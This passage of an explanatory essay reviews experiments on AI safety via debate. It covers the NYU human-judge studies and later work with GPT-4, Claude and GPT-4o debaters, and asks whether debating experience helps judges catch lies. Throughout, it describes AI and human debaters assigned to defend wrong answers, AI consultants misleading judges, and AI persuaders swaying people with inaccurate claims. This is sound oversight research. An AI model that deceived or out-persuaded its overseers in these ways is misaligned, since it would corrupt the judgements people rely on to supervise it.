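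The researchers told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Irving and colleagues had proposed that judges automatically vote against anyone caught lying, but the researchers left this rule out because an honest debater might have misread the story. Judges still developed a habit of punishing obvious lies.

Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no relevant knowledge. Their first estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. This separates judging from prior knowledge, but it doesn't test one of the main worries about tournament adjudicators, that they might ignore what they know.

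### Scoring and feedback

Judges received a score for each debate:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1.

Suppose a judge assigns a 70% probability to the correct answer. Leaving aside the penalty for earlier rounds, stopping now would score log₂(0.7), or about −0.51. If one more round raises the probability to 90%, the score improves to log₂(0.9) − 0.05, or about −0.20. If the dishonest debater instead persuades the judge in that round and the probability falls to 10%, the score drops to about −3.37.

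Judges score best on average under this rule when they report what they believe. Someone who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% will average about −0.72 before the penalty for length. If the same person always reports 99%, the average falls to −1.34, which is worse than reporting 50% every time. The rule therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily, but a low score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, because the researchers paid judges by the hour.

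After each debate, everyone learned the correct answer and filled in a form about why the judge had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to go over sessions that had gone badly. Advice from these meetings included not believing a debater merely because they engaged with the judge's questions, and telling a consultant which rival story the judge suspected, since the consultant would then try harder to disprove it and might be caught in a lie.

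The researchers deliberately provided this kind of feedback, which debaters do not normally get at tournaments. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research plan that NYU shared with the AI company Anthropic. The plan called for a judge "explicitly and extensively trained" on questions with known answers, working with a fixed group of debaters. When Anthropic trained an AI judge in a similar way, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. People may learn at a different rate, but practice and feedback plausibly raised accuracy by several points at NYU too.

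### Accuracy and confidence

The group completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy, with their final answers grouped into confidence bands ten percentage points wide. An error of 0.11 means an average gap of 11 percentage points.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
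|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate (GPT-4) | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy (GPT-4) | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for how many debates and consultancies each judge had done. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%. On that estimate, judges in human debates got more than three-quarters of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

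The consultancy sessions started in June, after the judges had been practising for months, so practice probably doesn't explain why they did better in debate. However, the consultants had also had more time to learn how to mislead them.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. One judge who was not fooled had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body is altered for life on another planet, was gaining superhuman powers or getting a shorter prison sentence. The consultant argued for the powers. The judge noticed a gap between two quotations and asked for the missing text. The consultant supplied the words on either side but left out the middle, so the judge insisted on seeing all of it. The missing words were that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge's confidence in the correct answer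 rose from 60% to 90%. The exchange took a lot of patience, and Michael and colleagues describe it as untypical of the consultancies. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted the line immediately.

With GPT-4, the researchers found no clear difference between debate and consultancy. The model was bad at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Judges also found tricks that worked on it, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the correct answer. The same group later tried debates about computer code with judges who couldn't program, but gave up after two small pilots for much the same reason, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. These experiments don't show how debaters would cope with an AI system that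 lies well.

The judges were better at deciding debates than at estimating how likely they were to be right. In human debates, they were too cautious when they reported less than 90% confidence and too confident when they reported more. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A developer who used only those verdicts would raise accuracy from 84% to just 88%.

This lowered the judges' scores. They averaged −0.89, but would have averaged about −0.77 if they had reported 84% in every debate, however clear or close it seemed, and been right just as often.

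Some former debaters believe that debating teaches people to distrust the feeling of being convinced. These judges seem to have had that caution when they were moderately confident but not when they were most confident, even though the scoring rule penalized overconfidence and they saw the right answer every time. People without debating experience might have been even more overconfident.

### Why judges got debates wrong

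Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged each with one or more likely causes. Their percentages imply about 24 such debates, so each percentage in the table represents only a few cases.

| Likely cause | Share of wrong verdicts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
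| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Honest debater did not respond to the other side | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 3 |
| Judge changed their mind and stopped immediately | 8% | 2 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 2 |

If debaters mainly rewarded good performances, the last cause should have been among the most common. Even combined with the three cases where judges relied on superficial behaviour, it accounts for at most five debates, about 3% of all those the group held. This is some evidence that debaters can avoid rewarding rhetoric, at least when they are asked to find the true answer and shown their mistakes.

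This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers tagged the errors themselves. The four who did the tagging had also debated and judged in the experiment, so they may have been explaining some of their own mistakes. People who fall for a well-phrased argument usually think it was a good argument. Rhetoric is also hard to separate from the other causes. A dishonest debater who appeals to a judge's false intuition is using a kind of persuasion that champion debaters are presumably good at. If those seven cases also counted as rhetoric, rhetoric could have played a part in as many as half of the errors.

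The tags also cover only wrong verdicts, although judges can reach the right answer for bad reasons. In one debate that the researchers picked at random to publish, a judge had to decide whether an alien people lived on only one planet or had died out except for their royal family. The debater for the second answer offered no evidence and eventually asked the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. The judge gave the first answer 99%, complaining that the debate had gone on too long and that this debater's emojis were annoying, even if the debater was the honest one. The table leaves out this debate because the verdict was correct.

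The most surprising figure is the 38% of errors in which the judge missed a clear argument, because keeping track of arguments is supposed to be what debaters do best. The format may partly explain this. Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, so a judge might come back to a debate days later. Tournament adjudicators, by contrast, hear a whole round in one sitting and take notes throughout.

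Judges in the NYU experiment could stop a debate too early, which tournament adjudicators can't do because speeches have fixed lengths and the decision comes after the last one. One NYU debate was about whether a coldly logical character felt any emotion about killing someone. After one round, the judge thought the debater who said he did had made a weak argument and doubted there would be much more to say. The judge stopped there, before either debater had replied to the other, with 70% confidence in the wrong answer.

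If judges had been right in every debate where their error had one of the two early-stopping tags, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. A rule against stopping early would probably have raised accuracy by less than that, because some judges would have got those debates wrong anyway. Stopping early did not always lead to a mistake. In another of the randomly chosen debates, the judge stopped after one round, 99% confident, reasoning that a prisoner would not feel excited, and was right.

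Some of the transcripts do suggest tournament habits. In one debate the researchers chose as an example, the question was whether an official, Perat, trusted a woman named Evelyn because she had fooled him, or had read her mind and manipulated her. The first answer was correct, but the debater defending it lied about a side issue, claiming that another woman had killed Evelyn's father. The opponent exposed the lie and, in typical tournament language, said that the first debater had "dropped" a point and still had the burden of proving that Perat trusted Evelyn.

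The judge decided that the opponent had better proof about the killing and assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer. But Perat could have trusted Evelyn regardless of who killed her father. The lie was a reason to doubt the honest debater's other claims, but hardly enough to make the judge almost certain. A tournament adjudicator could properly have given the round to the side that won the main dispute. Here, the judge lost 6.6 points before the length penalty, compared with the 1 point they would have lost by answering 50%.

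### The "Cool War" debate

The fullest example in the transcripts is a debate about the story "The Cool War", whose hero, Pashkov, is a Russian spy. The question was why Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the opening round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which the police arrest the Cubans and find their weapons, and the Cubans complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer, saying that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, although it did. The judge then asked the honest debater to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov,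 and asked the dishonest debater to quote the arms deal in full.

The honest debater protested and pointed to the words about the weapons. The judge apologised, wrote that they were not sure where their mind had been the week before, and moved to 60% for the correct answer. The judge still didn't understand how buying arms had led to the arrest.

In the third round, the honest debater explained that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, where the authorities found it. Pashkov planted the invoice, and the police arrested the Cubans, after the conversation the dishonest debater was relying on. The dishonest debater spent the turn quoting as much as possible of the passage the judge had asked for, including the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket, which supported the honest side. The judge assigned the correct answer a 99% probability and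 ended the debate, explaining that Pashkov seemed to be using the Cubans as scapegoats, that the honest side's evidence came later in the story, and that the dishonest side "hasn't contested any of it".

Much of this was good judging. The judge admitted a mistake, asked about the gap in the honest debater's story, and made the dishonest debater produce a passage that damaged their own case. The judge's final reason is more questionable because it resembles the tournament rule on dropped arguments.

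Going from 60% to 99% confidence multiplies the odds by 66. If the dishonest debater would have let a false claim about the invoice pass unchallenged 10% of the time, their silence multiplies the odds by 10, and the rest of the evidence has to supply a factor of 6.6, which the planted invoice and the order of events could easily do. But the judge had asked this debater to use their limited space on a long quotation. If that would have led them to let 80% of false claims pass, their silence multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the rest of the evidence has to supply a factor of about 53. The judge chose the right answer, but 99% was a bit too high unless the invoice was nearly conclusive.

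The researchers ran the same question in the other settings. In one, a human consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about disturbances close to the United States. The judge suspected the consultant was hiding something and asked for the best evidence on the other side. The consultant mentioned the arrest but never the invoice in the stolen car. After 11 speeches, the judge ended with 60% confidence in the wrong answer. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, both quoted the line about the invoice, but they repeated themselves so much that the judge called the argument circular and stopped at 65% confidence in the correct answer.

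The researchers presumably chose this question because it shows debate at its best. The consultancy judge asked sensible questions for much longer and still failed, which suggests that much of the judges' success in debate depended on having an opponent who knew where to look in the story.

### Differences between judges

Some judges were better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

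Luck could explain part of this. If the two each judged 18 debates, a judge whose true accuracy was 90% would have about a 15% chance of a perfect record. Among 19 participants, one or two such records would not be very surprising. The average judge decided only about eight human debates, so one or two more wrong decisions could easily move someone from the top half to the bottom half.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates real differences between judges from chance. The model expresses accuracy in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of being right. For human debate, the average judge was at 1.8, or about 86% accuracy. The estimated variance between judges was 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below average would be at 1.35, or 79% accuracy, and one standard deviation above would be at 2.25, or 90%.

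Replacing the first of these judges with the second would halve the number of errors, so telling them apart would be worth a recruiter's time. The result is also more encouraging than the research on lie detection, where people hardly differ in ability. But the range is estimated from 19 people, most of whom had a similar background. Judges from more varied backgrounds might differ more.

The judges seemed to differ more when the expert was an AI consultant. For those sessions, the statistical model added a variance of 2.8, which implies a range from about 52% to 97% for judges one standard deviation either side of the average. These figures are very rough because there were only 76 sessions. If the difference is real, a likely explanation is that some judges had worked out how to get GPT-4 to reveal that it was defending a wrong answer. That skill may be of little use with other models,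 and a recruiter who tested candidates on an old model might select for it by mistake.

The researchers did not say whether the two best judges were debaters. Fifteen of the 19 participants had debating experience, so two chosen at random would both have it about 61% of the time. Even if the two best judges were debaters, that would be very weak evidence that debaters judge better.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate debating skill

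An accuracy of 84% is a good result for a group made up largely of debaters. It suggests that tournament experience did not stop them from judging for truth when asked to. But the results are consistent with debating having made them either better or slightly worse judges.

Michael and colleagues did not compare judges by background, and their participants would not have allowed much of a comparison. Only four had less than a year of competitive debating. Three of them were members of the research team and the fourth was the student of Jewish legal argument, so they were not typical non-debaters. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) put the data in a public archive, but a new analysis would have the same problem. If everyone had judged equally often, those four would have decided about 32 human debates. The difference in accuracy between them and the rest would have a margin of error of about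 14 percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between individuals.

Everyone also got the same practice and feedback, so some participants might have been mediocre judges in February and good ones by August, whatever they had done before. The researchers could have learned more about the effect of debating by testing each judge once at the start, before anyone saw a correct answer, and by including people with no background in argument. But they were studying the protocol, so they had good reason to make their judges as capable as possible first.

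The judges' skill is also hard to separate from the debaters'. Most of the debaters came from the same team as the judges. They knew what their teammates would find convincing, used the same shorthand (such as "ev" for evidence), and had served as judges themselves. An honest debater who understands the judge this well can quickly answer the right question, which raises the judge's accuracy. A dishonest debater also benefits, but still has to explain away the evidence in the story. An AI debater would not share this background unless it had learned from similar judges, and judges from elsewhere might have struggled with the shorthand.

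Michael noted in his talk that the experiment covered only one kind of task, which also limits the result. Debaters could quote from the story, and the software guaranteed that the quotations were real. Judges had no political or personal stake in questions about fiction, such as why a spy sold arms to the Cubans. In a debate about immigration or nuclear power, they would have opinions and might not be able to check the evidence.

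A fairer test would have people with and without debating experience judge the same debates, which the NYU group did not do. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, later collected some of the information needed for this comparison by asking 369 judges of AI debates about their experience taking part in debates and evaluating them.

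## Results with judges not recruited from debating

Several research groups have tested AI debate on judges they hired online without looking for debaters. Their results show how accurate such judges can be, and how much accuracy depends on things besides the judge, such as the kind of question. They can't show how debaters would have judged the same debates.

### Untrained judges and unfamiliar science

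*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, with 507 participants in five experiments. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and had to have English as a first language and a 95% approval rate on the site. They did not need debating experience, and the paper's description of them doesn't mention it. Each person judged only one debate, with no training or feedback.

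The debates covered ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers kept the number who chose the true statement roughly equal to the number who chose the false one. Participants then chose between two narrower statements, said how confident they were, read a debate about those statements and chose again.

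In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government had paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic flight proved unviable. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The honest debater said that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over the country in 1973, and that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had begun commercial service in 1976. The other debater answered that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

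A judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check any of this, because the instructions ruled out looking things up. A judge who was good at catching inconsistencies might have turned against the honest side, whose own dates put the ban three years before Concorde's first commercial flight. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be due to flaws in the questions.

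In the main debate experiment, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) were right before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. In consultancy, where 80 judges questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The debate judges would probably have improved a little even if the debates had been useless. More than half of them started with the wrong answer, so judges who changed their minds at random would mostly have moved to the right one. If the 23 judges who switched had been a random sample of the 92, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. It rose by 16, so the debates did help. But with only 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

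Two of the other experiments allow a better estimate, because participants read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it. With these included, the accuracy of all 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%. After reading the debate, 58 judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 did the reverse. The gain is closer to 10 points than 16. The final accuracy is above chance, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

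In the main experiment, accuracy rose more among judges who began with a false general belief (from 20% to 44%) than among those whose general belief was true (from 62% to 70%). But more than half of the judges with a false general belief still chose the false statement after reading the debate. Neither group was large enough for its gain to be statistically significant by itself.

Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. After the debate about American policy, the question might be whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question that was debated. This suggests that people may have learned something general about the topic, although 89 judges could also have scored 58% by luck.

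AI judges usually started out more accurate and had less room to improve. When the researchers assigned no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Confident verdicts and votes

Irving and colleagues hoped developers could leave debates out of training when judges were unsure of the answer. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. Across the main debate experiment and the deliberation data, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cutoff to 85 left only 28% of the verdicts and increased accuracy by one more percentage point.

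Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more were wrong a quarter of the time, so a developer who trained AI debaters on only those verdicts would still reward many successful lies. The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 doesn't necessarily mean an 85% chance of being right.

After collecting the data, the researchers also combined verdicts by sorting 216 judges into 72 panels of three, so that everyone on a panel had read a debate on the same question. A majority vote was right for 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighted voting, which gives more influence to confident judges, went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. But after the debate it was right for only two more panels than majority voting.

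The members' beliefs mattered far more than the voting rule. With weighted voting, 31 of the 36 panels in which most members held a true general belief reached the right answer, compared with 16 of the 36 in which most held a false one. A recruiter could not rely on voting to correct a mistaken view that the panel's members shared.

Discussion did not help much either. In one experiment, 127 judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everybody to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. When individual judges instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

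### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many have strong feelings. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 34 with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The survey covered demographics, politics and beliefs about the pandemic, but they don't list debating experience among the topics.

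All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore not typical members of the public, and they may have shared some qualities with good debaters.

The judges had to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that droplets from talking can stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. The judges answered before and after following three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and they could question either debater. The debaters could cite web sources, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges could not read those sources.

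The table shows accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The 15.2-point improvement that the paper highlights for mainstream judges is the difference between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. It is so large mainly because consultancy made these judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, with no opposing debater to give reasons for keeping it, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time.

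Part of debate's 10-point overall advantage over consultancy may come from the choice of judges. Those who judged debates had already practised on consultancies, and the researchers had dropped those whose reasoning seemed weakest. The judges' initial answers were about equally accurate in both settings, so the selected judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at following an argument. The rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable evidence that debate helped, because both figures come from the same sessions.

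The equal gains are only weak evidence that debate can overcome strong beliefs. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general outlook can't have affected their answers to these particular claims very much. One true claim, for instance, was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. A sceptic might accept that more readily than someone who trusts masks.

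Judges who were more confident in a wrong first answer were less likely to correct it after the debate. A third of those who were at least 70% confident switched to the right answer, compared with half of those with moderate confidence and 62% of those below 40%. Among confident judges whose first answer was right, 13% switched to a wrong one.

The judges' final confidence was better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 (lower is better). This Brier scale is half the size of the one used for the forecasters, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would have scored 0.21. Like the debaters at New York University (NYU), these judges would have scored slightly better if they had reported the same confidence every time.

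The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judgements of claims about climate change. Debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. It was 10 points for COVID-19, so presumably nearer 4 for climate change.

The results on both subjects show little about whether judges fall for rhetoric. Rahman and colleagues found that debaters in the COVID-19 debates relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport, tell stories or arouse sympathy, so these debates rarely tested whether emotional appeals would sway a judge.

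### Trained judges and hidden stories

Parrish and colleagues (2022) ran the earliest experiments with short written debates. They used human debaters, first with one turn, in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and then with two. Neither version made judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues. Debaters cannot rebut each other in one turn and have little room to do so in two.

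*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with longer debates between AI systems. The stories came from the same reading test that the NYU researchers used. They were again hidden from the judges, and software again marked which quotations were real. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model. They drafted each argument 16 times, and a second AI system picked the most persuasive version.

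The judges came from Pareto, a company that finds people for data work through referrals. Thirty people went through training, and the researchers kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The researchers deliberately did not use the correct answers to choose judges, since nobody would have those answers when supervising a very capable AI system. The main account of the study doesn't say whether any of the judges had debated.

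These judges had far more practice than the participants from Prolific. They spent five weeks on seven batches of questions while the researchers refined the experiment, then judged a final batch of 47 questions over four weeks. They received feedback only during their initial training.

The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Readers with the full text score about 89% on the test's hard questions, and probably higher on the unambiguous ones used in this experiment, so debate brought the judges fairly close to the accuracy of people who had read the story.

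In some debates, the judges could comment or ask questions after each round, but this did not make them more accurate. Competitive debaters might be good at asking pointed questions, but this skill may be less useful for judging than it seems, at least when the debaters in the round already quote the relevant passages. Questions might help more when an honest debater has misunderstood what is confusing the judge, as happened in Irving and Askell's informal trial.

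The judges were also somewhat underconfident. When they read a finished debate, they reported at least 75% confidence in about two-thirds of cases and were right in 94% of those. The NYU judges were overconfident when they felt most sure. Some of this difference may be due to the scale, because Khan and colleagues capped reported confidence at 95%.

When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest AI had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The most common cause of error at NYU was similar. A better judge can sometimes compensate by asking the debaters for more, but cannot weigh a passage that neither side has quoted, so recruiting different judges would do little to prevent many of these mistakes.

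In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters seemed to lead to more accurate verdicts, because persuasion helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the verdicts less accurate.

Five of the Pareto judges later took part in the NYU group's abandoned pilots on computer code, but each pilot had only ten debates, too few to conclude much about the judges.

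### Why the percentages do not rank the judges

The table compares these studies with the NYU experiment, in which most of the judges were debaters. It gives each study's main result from debates with human judges. The COVID-19 result leaves out the later climate claims.

| Study | Judges | Task | Source text hidden from judges? | Debaters | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People without full access to the text | Reading comprehension | At least partly | Humans | No improvement |
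| NYU | 19 trained people, 15 with debating experience | Questions about stories | Yes | Humans | About 50% → 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained people from Pareto | Questions about stories | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% → 88% (60% is for people who saw no debate) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 people selected from Prolific | Claims about COVID-19 | Yes, web sources | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 untrained people from Prolific | Statements about science and technology | No | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% |

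The differences between groups in the last column should not be read as the effect of debating experience. The Pareto judges rank first, 4 points ahead of the NYU debaters, who are about 26 points ahead of the other participants from Prolific.

The 4-point gap between 88% and 84% could be due to chance, since the NYU figure alone, based on 154 debates, has a margin of error of about 6 points. The experiments also differed in ways that would affect any judge. NYU's judges could stop after a single round, while the Pareto judges always saw three. Some NYU questions were flawed, whereas Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous.

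Comparing only the debates between AI systems would be no fairer. The NYU judges were right in 78% of those, 10 points below the Pareto judges. But GPT-4 argued poorly at NYU, while the Pareto judges read the best of 16 attempts at each argument by a newer model. The NYU judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, so changing the debaters can move a group's accuracy by several points even with the same judges.

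The studies also started with different error rates, so it helps to compare the share of the original errors that debate removed. That share was about 68% at NYU and 70% in the Pareto study, but only 19% for the claims about COVID-19 and 28% for the statements about science.

One of the two high figures comes from a study whose judges were mostly debaters, and the other from a study that did not recruit debaters, so debating experience is unlikely to explain the difference between the high and low figures. The kind of evidence available to judges is a more likely explanation. In both story experiments, the judge could trust that a marked quotation was real. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges of claims about COVID-19 and science could not look up the sources and facts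 under dispute, so they had to decide whom to believe.

Training is another possible explanation. The story judges had weeks or months of practice and at least some feedback. Participants in the main science experiment had none, and those who judged claims about COVID-19 had practised only on a few consultancies. Since the groups with better evidence also had more training, these studies can't show which mattered more. They also can't show whether debaters would have done better than 57.6% on the science statements. Debaters might have noticed more weak arguments, or they might have marked the honest side down for its mistake about Concorde.

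The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that people don't need a background in competitive debating to reach high accuracy on at least one kind of task, choosing between two answers about a hidden text when software verifies the quotations. This assumes that most of the 21 Pareto judges had not been debaters. That is probably true because few people are, although a company that recruits by referral could recruit a cluster of people with similar backgrounds. If most were not debaters, a recruiter who accepted only debaters would have turned most of these judges away.

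## Whether debating skill protects against highly persuasive AI

The AI debaters in the experiments with human judges had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Training them that way through self-play would probably make them much more persuasive. Competitive debaters have spent years persuading people and listening to others try, which might make them harder to fool. But persuading and resisting persuasion may be different skills, and there is much more evidence about the first.

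### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

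All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, spent an average of eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems were leading models from 2025 and 2026, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

The table shows how far each group of people moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

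| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' effect was 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately and, after allowing for chance, found nobody who had a larger effect than the AI systems. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

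The elite debaters did only about a point better than the top performers in the online contest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those performers were ordinary survey participants whom the researchers had picked from 1,154 entrants by measuring their persuasiveness. They had not chosen the proposals and had no paid research time. So even for persuasion, the researchers could use a short test to find people nearly as good as champion debaters.

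Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which could be chance. The debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6.

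These results are about debaters as persuaders. Online survey participants received the arguments, and the researchers did not ask the debaters to judge any. Losing to an AI system at persuasion doesn't show that a debater would be fooled by it, but it does suggest that debaters have no special knowledge of persuasion that AI systems lack.

The conversations also had no opponent, so they were closer to consultancy than to AI debate. In a debate, an equally persuasive system would argue the other side, so a liar might move the judge by much less than 13 points. Participants were also giving opinions on policy, so there was no right answer and no reward for finding one.

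Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that studies like this overstate how much AI persuades people in real life, because participants have agreed to pay attention. In one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the campaign's AI chatbots. This is a good objection to alarming predictions about elections, but it applies less to AI debate, where a judge's job is to read everything the debaters write.

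The effect of a conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would be little help to a judge who decides immediately after reading, when the effect is strongest.

### Keeping track of many claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won mainly because they supplied more information. Without limits on length and speed, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. With those limits, they made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. An earlier study by the same group, published in *Science* in 2025, also found that conversations with more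 checkable claims were more persuasive.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the total number of claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

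The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. With coaching, the debaters averaged between 4 and 5 claims per conversation, up from about 3, yet they tied with a limited AI that made 12. The limits also made the AI briefer and slower, so the tie doesn't show which change mattered more.

Tournament training in following many arguments at once could make a judge less vulnerable to a highly persuasive AI, or more so. Suppose two AI debaters disagree about whether a bridge is safe. One makes 37 claims and the other answers 12 of them. A judge without notes may come away with only a vague impression that the first debater is knowledgeable, but one who kept a flow, the argument-by-argument notes that policy debate judges take, can see which 25 claims went unanswered.

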